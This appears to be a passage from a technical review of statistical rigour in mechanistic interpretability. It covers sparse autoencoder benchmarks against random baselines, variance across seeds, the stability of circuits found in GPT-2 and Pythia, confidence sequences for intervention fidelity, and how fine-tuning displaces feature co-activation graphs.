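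These proxies can be checked on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. They gave four autoencoder designs the correct feature count and sparsity. All four had about the same reconstruction score, explaining about 71 percent of the variance, but TopK recovered 43 percent of the true features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, almost all of them the most common ones.

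### Scores on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the random-network test to autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on trained Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of those models. One version had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones. As a further control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word's usual vector.

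In the largest model, the interpretability ratings for trained and random networks overlapped, while those for the noise control were close to chance. Reconstruction scores followed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and random networks was wider in the smaller models. Earlier work on a one-layer model also found a clear difference.

The noise control result shows that the rating isn't high for just any feature. Features of a random network can be easy to describe because many of them respond to one particular word, and "the word 'percent'" is an accurate description of such a feature. The rating does measure how well a description predicts a feature's activity. But a high rating isn't evidence that the model learned the concept, because a network that had learned nothing could get the same rating.

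Heap and colleagues found a simple measure that did distinguish trained networks from random ones. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activity was spread over different words. The spread increased with depth in trained networks, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract ideas, but stayed low in random ones. They claim that an average rating can't establish that autoencoders find more in trained networks than in random ones, but they don't claim that autoencoders find nothing more.

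### Random dictionaries

A different null model keeps the trained language model and randomises part of the autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B with either the decoder's directions or the encoder's weights frozen at random values. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, each decoder direction could move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting point had to stay at 0.8 or above.

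In the paper's main comparison, these baselines score close to fully trained autoencoders: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that current scores aren't enough to establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features.

That conclusion is reasonable, but the close match depends heavily on the soft-frozen version, which is only partly random. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, so a vector of length 1 can have a learned component of length 0.6, whereas two unrelated directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. When the directions were completely fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58, and the editing score fell from 0.72–0.74 to 0.57–0.62. Sparse probing with a single feature was much less affected, scoring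 0.70 for both versions at one level of sparsity. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will match almost any concept by chance.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin tested harsher controls on another Gemma autoencoder. One control kept the trained encoder but shuffled the decoder's directions among the features. The other had random weights throughout, with a threshold set to match the original's sparsity.

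| Autoencoder | Interpretability rating | Sparse probing | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.790 | 0.858 | 0.697 |
| Directions shuffled | 0.790 | 0.857 | 0.290 |
| Entirely random | 0.694 | 0.744 | 0.291 |

The entirely random autoencoder did clearly worse on all three scores, so the scores do reflect some learning. But its sparse probing accuracy of 0.744 is still far above the 0.5 expected from guessing, so about two thirds of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing requires no learned features. If a paper reported the trained autoencoder's accuracy of 0.858 without the random control, readers might credit the whole advantage to what the autoencoder had learned.

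Shuffling the directions changed neither the interpretability rating nor the probing score, because both depend only on when a feature is active. They don't measure how the feature affects the model's output, so a high rating isn't evidence that the feature controls some behaviour.

### Noise in the scores and the size of claimed gains

Designers of new autoencoders usually compare them with older ones rather than random ones, and the differences in score are often small. To measure how much scores vary with the evaluation seed alone, Chanin evaluated one autoencoder with five seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, the scores of two autoencoders evaluated once each must differ by at least 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

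| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEL editing | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, one feature | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| Interpretability rating | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

(Targeted probe perturbation tests whether disabling a few features damages a probe for one profession, say, but spares the probes for others.)

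By this standard, evaluating each autoencoder once on the five-dataset probing test is not enough to reliably detect the 0.03 gap that Korznikov and colleagues reported between trained and partly random autoencoders. Using 113 datasets instead of five reduces the noise considerably. However, the thresholds come from a single autoencoder, and the noise differed by up to a factor of about two across the four autoencoders Chanin tested.

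They also leave out training noise. Chanin compared four variants of one design under three training seeds. The differences between variants were clearly larger than chance would produce on only 7 of 34 scores, and four of those seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error. On nine scores, every seed favoured a different variant. This is weaker evidence of noise than it seems, because picking winners at random would produce about 13 such cases. All three seeds ranked the variants in the same order on reconstruction error, so the variants did differ in at least that respect. On most of the other scores, no variant was reliably best.

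More runs don't fix a proxy that measures the wrong thing. Chanin built artificial activations with known features and compared 35 trained autoencoders with a perfect one that used the true features exactly. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the trained ones on spurious correlation removal, a test of how well an autoencoder can remove an unwanted association from a probe. On real models, scores on this test and on targeted probe perturbation often got worse as training went on. Sparse probing did better, and its scores had correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9 with true quality. But at its usual setting, nearly every autoencoder scored above 0.99 on simple artificial features, which made good ones hard to tell apart.

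Some claimed gains are far larger than the noise between seeds. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) gives each feature a group of directions instead of one, to reduce problems such as absorption, in which a general feature like "starts with L" fails to activate on "lion" because a more specific feature activates instead. Across three seeds on GPT-2, full absorption was 8.7 percent (standard deviation 0.6), compared with 21.4 percent (standard deviation 2.1) for the best older design. The 12.7-point reduction has a standard error of about 1.3, so noise between seeds is not a plausible explanation.

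The new design also had a lower interpretability rating, 83.2 percent compared with 86.3 to 88.4 percent for the older ones. That drop exceeds Chanin's 1.6-point threshold, so it is probably real too. Dalili and Mahdavi suggest that one phrase can't easily describe a group that covers several related ideas. If they are right, a lower rating doesn't necessarily mean a worse autoencoder, but a researcher who looked only at that rating would have rejected the design.

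Dalili and Mahdavi also measured absorption for ten families of concepts, such as months and colours. The TopK design averaged 52.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 18 points between seeds. A single TopK run could, by chance, have scored much closer to the new design's 23.9 percent.

### Tests against simple baselines

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by testing whether autoencoders help with a practical task. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes trained on autoencoder features with ordinary logistic regression on the raw activations. They tested conditions where the features might have helped, including scarce training data, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data, but the autoencoder probes did worse.

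*AxBench* (2025) reports a similar result for steering. Asking for a concept in the prompt worked better than steering with an autoencoder feature. Steering with the difference between the average activation on texts with the concept and the average on texts without it also worked better.

The choice of baseline can determine the result of such comparisons. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and tried to explain why they disagree. Some favourable results on classifying text came from comparing autoencoder features with the model's activations at the last word alone. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoder probes lost much of their apparent advantage once the baseline could also combine activations from the whole text.

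Comparisons unfavourable to sparse autoencoders can also be uneven. On a benchmark for making a model answer in a chosen language, the difference-in-means method scored 84.5 with raw activations and 42.3 with autoencoder features. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that the two versions used different layers, so the gap can't be attributed to the autoencoder alone.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) partly rebut *AxBench* in *Steering LLMs?*. They used labelled examples to choose and name the features, and steering with those features came close to the benchmark's results for a fine-tuned LoRA adapter. This suggests that part of the earlier failure came from picking the wrong features from the dictionary. But anyone with labelled examples can also calculate a difference in averages, which is much simpler than training an autoencoder. The better case for autoencoders is that they need no labels and may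 find concepts nobody thought to look for. Neither probing nor steering towards a known concept tests that advantage.

### Features with causal effects

Interventions can provide evidence that the proxy scores lack. Dalili and Mahdavi found a group of directions in the language model Mistral-7B that was active on the names of months. When they removed the group's component from the model's activations as it completed sentences, the probability of a month as the next word fell from 86.1 to 40.9 percent. Removing a random component left it at 86.1. In sentences where a month was unlikely, adding a vector from the group raised the probability from 5.6 to 78.7 percent at the higher of two strengths. Random vectors of the same length raised it only to 5.9.

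These effects are so large, and the random controls change so little, that the exact error bars hardly matter for this model. The intervention also avoids a common flaw. Replacing an activation with the autoencoder's edited reconstruction removes whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct, which can change the model's behaviour. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the change that the edit makes to the reconstruction, which leaves the rest of the activation intact.

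A successful edit may still not reveal how the model normally works. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample by Makelov and colleagues, who built a direction from two parts, one that varied with the concept but had no influence on the output, and one that could influence the output but was normally inactive. Patching along the combined direction changed the model's answer through a route the model had not been using, so an explanation of its ordinary behaviour based on this edit would have been wrong.

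### Different features from the same data

Méloux and colleagues call beating a random network "a very low bar". Doing so rules out one bad explanation but doesn't show that the proposed explanation is the only one that fits. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data would determine its value, and Méloux and colleagues argue that many interpretability questions don't meet this condition. An autoencoder could pass every test above even if another, equally good one divided the same activations into different features.

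In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random starting weights. They paired each feature in one autoencoder with a counterpart in the other, using an algorithm that maximises the overall similarity of the pairs. A feature counted as shared if the encoder and decoder weights gave it the same counterpart, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both. Autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30 percent of their features, and those with about 32,000 features trained on a small Pythia model shared 42 percent.

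The share of features found in only one autoencoder fell slowly as more autoencoders were trained. With nine seeds on the Pythia model, about 35 percent of a typical autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the other eight. Longer training increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. The older design with the sparsity penalty was more consistent across seeds than TopK, so the 30 percent figure doesn't apply to autoencoders in general.

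Unshared features had lower interpretability ratings on average, but some rated highly. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, though its closest match under another seed was unrelated. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a complete list of the features a model uses. Failing to find a feature for deception in one dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent deception.

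Part of the disagreement between seeds may come from forcing each concept into a single direction. In Mistral-7B, the activations for the twelve months form a ring, and Dalili and Mahdavi identified 77 features in an ordinary autoencoder that responded to month names. A ring can be split into separate directions in many ways, and different starting weights could lead to different splits. If this is the main cause of the disagreement, groups of directions should match across seeds much better than single features do.

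## Circuits found in GPT-2 and how much they vary

Searching for circuits can also produce several different explanations of one model, even when the search involves no training. The standard test case is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers and about 124 million parameters. IOI is the naming task from Bai and colleagues' audit, where the model should name Mary as the person John gives a drink to. Researchers measure the behaviour as the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".

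### How a circuit search works

Each layer of GPT-2 small has 12 attention heads, which move information from earlier words to later ones, and a block that processes each word separately. Every component takes the combined output of earlier components as input and adds its own output to it. This gives 32,491 possible connections between components, and a circuit is a small subset of them.

To score a connection, researchers run the model on a normal sentence and on a corrupted version that no longer points to "Mary". They then rerun the normal sentence with the signal on that connection replaced by its value from the corrupted run. The score is the resulting change in the model's output. For example, if the lead of "Mary" over "John" falls from 4 to 3, the connection scores −1.

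Scoring every connection this way on 1,000 sentences would take more than 32 million runs, so researchers usually approximate the scores. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates them for all connections at once. It multiplies the change in each connection's signal by the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in that signal. EAP-IG refines this by averaging the gradient over several points between the normal and corrupted versions. Researchers then average each connection's scores over the sentences and keep the strongest connections. Another method, ACDC, goes through the connections one at a time and removes each one that barely affects the output.

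The last step is to measure faithfulness, which is how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour. Researchers leave the circuit's connections intact and corrupt all the others. One measure is circuit error, the share of sentences on which the circuit and the full model give different answers.

### Resampling the sentences

The sentences are a sample, so the circuit is an estimate that another sample might change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much it changes. (All three also worked on the dead salmon paper.)

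They first calculated exact scores for GPT-2 small, without the EAP approximation. A connection's score typically varied between sentences with a standard deviation of about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. The search uses averages, which vary less. Over 100 sentences, a standard deviation equal to the mean gives a standard error of only 10 percent of the mean. But a search that keeps about 20 of 32,491 connections will have some just above the cut-off and others just below it, and a small change in the averages can swap them.

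Méloux and colleagues then repeated the whole search with EAP-IG on many versions of the data. They measured the overlap between two circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. These are the results for GPT-2 small on the IOI task.

| What changed | Average overlap | Circuit error (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences resampled from one dataset | 0.67 | 11% ± 2.7 |
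| New datasets of the same kind | 0.88 | 3% ± 0.7 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.89 | 1% ± 0.5 |

An overlap of 0.67 means that two circuits of 20 connections share about 16. Two random sets of 20 would almost never share even one, so the search clearly finds something about the model, though not exactly the same list each time.

Méloux and colleagues take the higher error in the first row as a sign that circuits generalise poorly to small changes in the data. However, the circuit from the original dataset also had an error of 11 percent, so resampling didn't make the circuits less faithful. The gap in overlap is also odd, because resampling is meant to imitate drawing a new dataset of the same size, so the first two rows should show similar overlap. Perhaps the new datasets were larger. Either way, 0.67 may exaggerate how much circuits from fresh data would differ.

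The circuits were less stable in a larger model, Llama-3.2-1B, where the overlap under resampling was 0.39 on the same task. But the outputs of those circuits didn't match the full model's on about two thirds of the sentences, so they would be poor explanations even if they were stable.

### Changing the method

The circuit depended more on the search method than on the sentences used. Méloux and colleagues ran seven versions of the search on the same IOI data and compared each circuit with the median circuit, which had 20 connections. The overlaps they report imply the following numbers of shared connections.

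| Scoring method | Connections kept | Shared with the median circuit | Circuit error |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG on inputs, three versions | 20 | 20 | 11–12% |
| EAP-IG on inputs, with separate averages for each word position | 21 | 18 | 14% |
| Gradient at the two end points only | 19 | 16 | 11% |
| EAP | 12 | 9 | 10% |
| EAP-IG on activations | 5 | 1 | 10% |

Some choices made no difference here, such as combining scores by their median instead of their sum. But one version found an equally faithful circuit of only five connections, just one of which was also in the median circuit. Either GPT-2 can arrive at the right name in several ways, or circuit error is too imprecise to distinguish a good circuit from a bad one.

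In a broader test, they varied several settings at once on a task where GPT-2 must name a year later than one in the prompt. The 330 resulting circuits used only 464 of the network's 32,491 connections between them, so they all fell within the same small part of the network. They still varied considerably within that part, and only a handful of connections appeared in more than 80 percent of the circuits.

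The type of corruption also matters. When Méloux and colleagues corrupted the input by adding random noise to the word vectors, the selected connections changed with the amount of noise. This isn't necessarily an error, because small and large disturbances can affect different parts of a model. But anyone claiming that a connection matters should state the size of the disturbance.

They recommend that papers rerun the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error. They also ask researchers to justify their settings and test other intervention strengths. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its average overlap is at least 0.8. GPT-2's IOI circuit would fall below that minimum under resampling but meet it on new datasets.

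A fixed threshold also doesn't account for the size of the circuit. On a subject-verb agreement task, GPT-2's circuits had an overlap of 1.00, but with the standard settings the circuit contained only one connection. The Jaccard index counts all connections equally, so replacing two weak connections lowers it as much as replacing the two strongest. A measure weighted by score might show that the strongest connections stay the same while the weaker ones change.

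### Different connections, same computation

Low overlap would matter most if different circuits meant different mechanisms. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, tested whether this was the case in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a sequence, producing "D" after "A B C D … A B C". The researchers drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. For each model and word set, they ran ACDC on three independent datasets, which produced 75 circuits.

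The circuits seemed specialised when compared by their connections. Circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands, by 0.013 to 0.032, and the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in every model. Circuits for rare words were also bigger in the four larger models. From these results alone, a researcher could have reported statistically significant evidence that language models process rare and common words through different mechanisms.

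Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether each band's own connections helped mainly with that band. They started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those found in only one. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 points on the band the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others, while the same number of random connections added about 1 point. Nearly all of the benefit therefore extended to the other bands. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered almost all of the full circuit's accuracy.

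Repeated searches on the same band gave a similar result. In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of the connections appeared in all three circuits from a band, yet each circuit worked as well on the other datasets as on its own. If several connections can do the same job, ACDC has to keep some and drop others, and small differences in the data can change which ones it keeps.

The evidence against specialisation is less complete than the evidence for broad sharing. The home band had a small but significant advantage, 1.6 to 2.9 points, in all five models. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to their method of corrupting connections, partly because the advantage was no longer significant when they replaced the signals with average values instead. But with average values, the estimated advantage in the three largest models was larger, at 5 to 7 points. It lost significance because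 the measurements were noisier, so the result can't rule out some specialisation.

They also checked that their tests could detect separate mechanisms at all. They trained small models to follow one of two rules depending on the first word of the prompt, either copying from the prompt or recalling an answer memorised in training. In six models where direct tests confirmed that the rules used different components, circuits for the two rules had an overlap of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This control shows that the tests can detect a complete separation, but not how well they would detect a partial one.

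### What counts as the same circuit

Whether circuits seem stable therefore depends on what researchers compare. In the largest Pythia model, two searches on the same band had an average overlap of 0.39 when compared connection by connection. But nearly all the attention heads that do the copying appeared in every condition, and the circuits were interchangeable in the answers they gave.

The same choice affects faithfulness. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit, including connections that the search rejected. This does not test any specific list of connections that a paper reports. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested the connections common to all conditions in the largest model. Accuracy was about 12 percent when they kept only those connections, and about 97 percent when they kept all the outgoing connections of the same components.

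These results come from copying in Pythia models, so they may not carry over to GPT-2 and the IOI task. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues in which circuits for individual IOI prompts fell into families that depended on the prompt's template. Some of the variation between sentences in GPT-2 could therefore be a real difference in how the model handles them, which averaging should not remove.

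Comparing models trained with different seeds is harder still. The numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so head 3 in one model has no particular counterpart in another, and counting shared connections makes little sense. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) proposes comparing components by their function, their position, when they form during training, how they interact with other components, and the structure of their weights. Trott tested two of these criteria on heads that attend to the previous word, using nine training seeds for each of four Pythia sizes. The heads formed at nearly the same time in every run, after roughly 1,000 training steps, but their positions varied. In the smallest model, they appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Trott measured only where the heads attended, not whether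 they affected the model's answers in the same way.

GPT-2 small is also a single checkpoint, so a retrained GPT-2 might perform the task differently even if the circuit is stable under resampling.

### Intervals that allow for looking early

Once researchers have a circuit, they can ask how precisely they have measured its effect. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, starts by defining the quantity to estimate:

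θ = E[Y(X, I)]

Here X is an input drawn from a stated population, I is an intervention drawn from a stated set, and Y is a score between 0 and 1. On the IOI task, the intervention copies the circuit's activations from a normal run into a corrupted one, and Y is the share of the lost behaviour that this restores:

Y = (patched − corrupted)/(normal − corrupted)

Suppose "Mary" leads by 4 in the normal run, trails by 2 in the corrupted run and leads by 3.5 after patching. Patching recovers 5.5 of the 6 points lost, or 92 percent. Recovery scores below 0 count as 0, and scores above 1 count as 1.

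Specifying the set of interventions matters because the result depends on it. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, Asiaee tested whether a version with half the units removed from one layer still behaved like the original when some of its activations were swapped between images. The two agreed 99.0 percent of the time when each unit had a 10 percent chance of being swapped, but only 68.9 percent of the time when the chance was 50 percent.

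Ordinary confidence intervals assume the researcher fixed the sample size in advance, but researchers often check results as they come in and stop when the results look convincing. Each look is another chance for noise to produce a misleading interval. With ten evenly spaced looks at ordinary 95% intervals, the chance that at least one excludes the true value is about 19% instead of 5%. As the number of looks grows, that chance approaches 100%.

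A confidence sequence solves this by giving an interval for every sample size, with a 95 percent chance that all of them contain the true value. The researcher can then look at any time and stop for any reason. A simple version divides the 5 percent error allowance among all possible sample sizes, giving sample size n a share of

δₙ = 6 × 0.05/(π²n²)

These shares add up to 0.05. The interval extends √(ln(2/δₙ)/(2n)) on either side of the average. After 2,000 interventions, this distance is 7.0 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for the same kind of interval with a sample size fixed in advance.

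Asiaee also uses a narrower version based on betting. For each possible value m of the true average, a hypothetical gambler starts with 1 dollar and bets on whether the next scores will be above or below m. If m is correct, the game is fair, and the gambler has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The method rules out any m against which the gambler reaches 20 dollars. When scores vary little, this happens quickly for wrong values of m, so the interval shrinks fast. In a test that checked the results after every ten samples and stopped once a chosen value was excluded, the resulting sequences of intervals contained the true value in 96.6 percent of 500 runs.

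On the IOI task, Asiaee compared circuits of five sizes in GPT-2 small.

| Heads in the circuit | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| 3 | 96.4% |
| 7 | 95.9% |
| 9 | 97.0% |
| 11 | 97.1% |
| 13 | 97.2% |

The simple intervals of ±7 points are too wide to support any of these differences statistically. The betting intervals, at about ±0.5 points, are still too wide to distinguish the circuits of 9, 11 and 13 heads from one another, or the 3-head circuit from the 7-head one. The largest gap, 1.3 points between 7 and 13 heads, only just exceeds the combined width of the intervals. It might not remain significant after correcting for the ten possible pairs, though a paired comparison on the same sentences could be more sensitive. The circuits came from several automated searches and an earlier hand analysis, but Asiaee reports the scores by circuit size, so the scores don't show which search method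 is best.

A difference can also lack support because the interval is wider than necessary. In the digit network, two ways of removing units gave results 3.3 points apart. The simple interval was ±6.7 points and included zero, while the betting interval was ±1.6 points and excluded it.

### The same code on a different GPU

Such intervals reflect variation from the choice of sentences and interventions, but not differences between computers, which can be large when the experiment itself involves training.

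Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden pathways to GPT-2 small. The pathways were inactive on all their ordinary prompts, but an intervention could switch them on. The model's task was to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". Because Liu and Chen could turn the pathways off, they knew which successful interventions depended on them. They tested several detectors by how often each gave a higher score to a success that used a hidden pathway than to a genuine one. This rate is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

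They reran one configuration with the same code, settings and seed on a different graphics processor (GPU). One detector's score fell from 0.72, which is moderately useful, to 0.51, which is no better than guessing. Another fell from 0.86 to 0.76. The limited number of interventions is unlikely to explain the 0.21-point drop, because its standard error would be only about 0.04 if the interventions were independent.

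The detectors were also scored on different sets of interventions. On the first GPU, 246 of 1,024 successful interventions used a hidden pathway, compared with 66 of 853 on the second. Some of the interventions rely on directions learned by optimisation, and Liu and Chen found that the optimisation ended differently on the two machines, so changing the GPU had much the same effect as changing the training seed. When they scored the detectors on all interventions instead of only the successful ones, the results were much closer, and their own detectors' scores hardly changed. One rerun can't show how large such shifts usually are, but the shift seen here is a good reason to average over many configurations, as they do in their main results.

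### What a narrow interval leaves open

Statisticians distinguish between estimation, which measures a quantity precisely, and identification, which establishes that the quantity answers the question. Asiaee states that confidence sequences address only estimation. The betting intervals put recovery at 95 percent or more for all five IOI circuits, which range from 3 to 13 heads. This is strong evidence that each circuit can restore most of the behaviour, but not that any of them is the mechanism.

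Instability may mean that several mechanisms fit equally well, but Méloux and colleagues point out that it can also come from too few sentences or a poor approximation, both of which researchers can fix. A search that always breaks ties in the same way will keep returning the same circuit, so a stable result doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism.

Suppose two heads can each supply the right name alone. Disabling only one head changes nothing, so its measured effect is zero, and testing more sentences only narrows the interval around zero. Restoring only one head in a corrupted run brings back the whole behaviour, so its measured recovery is 100 percent. Both measurements are accurate, but a reader could conclude from the first that neither head matters and from the second that each head is the whole mechanism. The concern is realistic because the original study of the IOI circuit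 found backup heads that take over when others are disabled. Disabling both heads together would reveal the redundancy, but a search across all pairs of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections would have to cover more than 500 million pairs.

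## What fine-tuning changes inside a model, measured against reruns

Model diffing compares a base model with a version fine-tuned from it, whereas circuit searches usually examine one finished model. Researchers attribute any differences between the two models to fine-tuning. These differences may be in average activations, in the features of a sparse autoencoder or in the connections between features.

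A feature that appears in the fine-tuned model didn't necessarily come from fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability, lists this as a challenge for the method. One remedy starts with an autoencoder trained on the base model and continues its training in stages, changing the text and the model separately. This helps separate the effects of new text and new weights, but it still relies on one fine-tuned model. A second run of the same recipe might have changed different features, just as it changed the benchmark scores in Kirouane and Petrocheilos's study.

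In *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, Chen, Le and colleagues (2026) measured how much a second fine-tuning run differs from the first by comparing the distance between a base model and its fine-tuned versions with the distance between those versions.

### A graph of features that are active together

Chen and colleagues' main model was Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, which they trained to call software functions. They gave each version the same 500 passages of general text and recorded activations at the end of each passage, in layers 14 and 22. Two TopK autoencoders turned these activations into 32,768 features per layer, of which 50 are active at a time. The autoencoders had been trained only on the base model, and the team applied them unchanged to every version, so a feature number always refers to the same direction.

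The strength of the connection between feature i in layer 14 and feature j in layer 22 is

wᵢⱼ = average over passages of zᵢ × zⱼ

where zᵢ and zⱼ are the two features' values. (For each passage, only the 2,000 largest products count.) The 10,000 strongest connections, or edges, form the model's co-activation graph. A strong edge means that two features tend to be active on the same passages, not that one causes the other.

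The displacement between two graphs is one minus the Jaccard index of their edges, the measure that Méloux and colleagues used to compare circuits.

If two graphs share 9,700 of their 10,000 edges, the union has 10,300 edges and the displacement is 1 − 9,700/10,300, or 0.058.

### Distances to the base and between reruns

Chen and colleagues ran supervised fine-tuning four times with different seeds, using LoRA adapters, 900 examples and 29 training steps. Any two of the resulting models were 0.0344 to 0.0381 apart, or about 180 edges. Each was 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the base model, or about 300 edges. Reruns therefore differed from one another by more than half the distance that researchers would attribute to training in an ordinary before-and-after comparison.

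The rerun band is the range of distances between reruns. A run is outside the band if it is further from the base than any two reruns are from each other.

| Recipe | Distance between reruns | Distance from base | Runs outside the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.0344–0.0381 | 0.0571–0.0615 | 5 of 5 |
| Supervised, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0222–0.0257 | 0.0442–0.0452 | 4 of 4 |
| DPO, 12 steps | 0.0298–0.0325 | 0.0317–0.0336 | 3 of 4 |
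| DPO, 29 steps | 0.0303–0.0334 | 0.0317–0.0356 | 1 of 4 |
| DPO, 60 steps | 0.0294–0.0329 | 0.0317–0.0367 | 3 of 4 |
| GRPO, 100–300 steps | 0.0354–0.0394 | 0.0338–0.0386 | 0 of 5 |

(The fifth supervised run is an earlier one, seeded differently. The DPO and GRPO runs all used Qwen3-1.7B.)

Supervised fine-tuning moves a model clearly farther from its base than reruns are from each other. In a preregistered replication on Llama with a different family of autoencoders, even the run closest to the base was 1.7 times as far from it as the two most distant reruns were from each other. The result also doesn't depend on LoRA. When Chen and colleagues updated all of Qwen's weights, reruns were 0.095 to 0.126 apart and 0.308 to 0.319 from the base.

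The DPO runs lie at the edge of their band. Their average distance from the base only rose from 0.033 to 0.034 between 12 and 60 steps, so small differences determine whether a run falls inside or outside. At 29 steps, between zero and three of the four runs fell outside, depending on which of five measures was used to compare the models. The band is probably a little too narrow, because every DPO run used the same order of training examples. When Chen and colleagues shuffled the order in four new 29-step runs, none fell outside.

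### What a number of reruns can certify

One supervised run was 17.8 standard deviations beyond the average distance between reruns. Chen and colleagues use this figure only to describe the size of the difference, because the standard deviation comes from six distances between only four models. Those distances are not independent, since each model appears in three of them, so the extremely small p-value that a normal distribution would give is not reliable.

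The paper derives a limit on the p-value from an argument about ranks. Suppose fine-tuning changes the graph no more than rerunning the recipe does, so that the base behaves like one more run. The base and the k reruns are then k + 1 interchangeable models. Call a model the odd one out if it is further from every other model than any two of the others are from each other. All k runs fall outside the band exactly when the base is the odd one out.

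Two models can't both be the odd one out. If a and c both were, take any third model g. Because a is the odd one out, a is further from g than c is. Because c is the odd one out, c is further from g than a is. Both can't be true. So at most one of the k + 1 models is the odd one out, each has the same chance, and

p ≤ 1/(k + 1)

Ranking a result against four reruns can't give a p-value below 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19 reruns. A larger effect raises the z-score but doesn't lower this minimum. Using the six pairwise distances among the four reruns doesn't lower it either. The comparison of BERT with random networks was limited in the same way.

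Chen and colleagues later trained 20 supervised runs. All 20 were outside the band, which gives p ≤ 1/21, or 0.048. That is barely significant by the usual convention, even though the distances make the effect clear. A rank argument can prove little with so few runs, so the evidence that supervised fine-tuning has an effect comes more from the size of the displacement and its replication in Llama.

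The argument also assumes that the base and the runs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping their labels wouldn't change the probabilities. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is literally true, because every run starts from the base, and they don't claim that the limit is conservative. If each run replaced its own random selection of edges, two runs would be about twice as far from each other as either is from the base. The base would then be in the middle of the runs and almost never the outlier, so the actual false alarm rate would be well below the limit.

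Exchangeability is more plausible if the noise comes mainly from which weak edges make the top 10,000, since that would affect the base model's graph as much as any other. There is some evidence that it does, because rebuilding the base model's graph on a different type of GPU moved it by 0.0367, about as far as retraining did.

### Four runs against four others

Comparing two fine-tuning recipes avoids treating the base model as a run. At 29 steps, the four supervised runs were 0.0571 to 0.0615 from the base, and the four DPO runs were 0.0317 to 0.0356. The gap between these ranges is about five times the width of either one.

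If the two recipes displaced the graph equally, all eight runs would be exchangeable. There are 70 ways to divide eight runs into two groups of four, and only two of them put the four largest distances in one group. The probability of separate ranges is therefore at most 2/70, or about 0.03. This is stronger evidence than 20 supervised runs gave in the comparison with the base, though it answers a different question. Chen and colleagues calculated the 0.03 after seeing the result. However, all 20 later supervised runs were further from the base than all four DPO runs. By chance, groups of 20 and four would have separate ranges only about once in 5,000 times.

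The comparison shows that one recipe moves the graph further than the other, but not why. The supervised recipe had a learning rate ten times as high, used some dropout (randomly switching off parts of the adapter during training) and had different training data. Any of these differences could contribute to the gap, and a lower learning rate would probably move the graph less.

### Why light reinforcement learning is a non-detection

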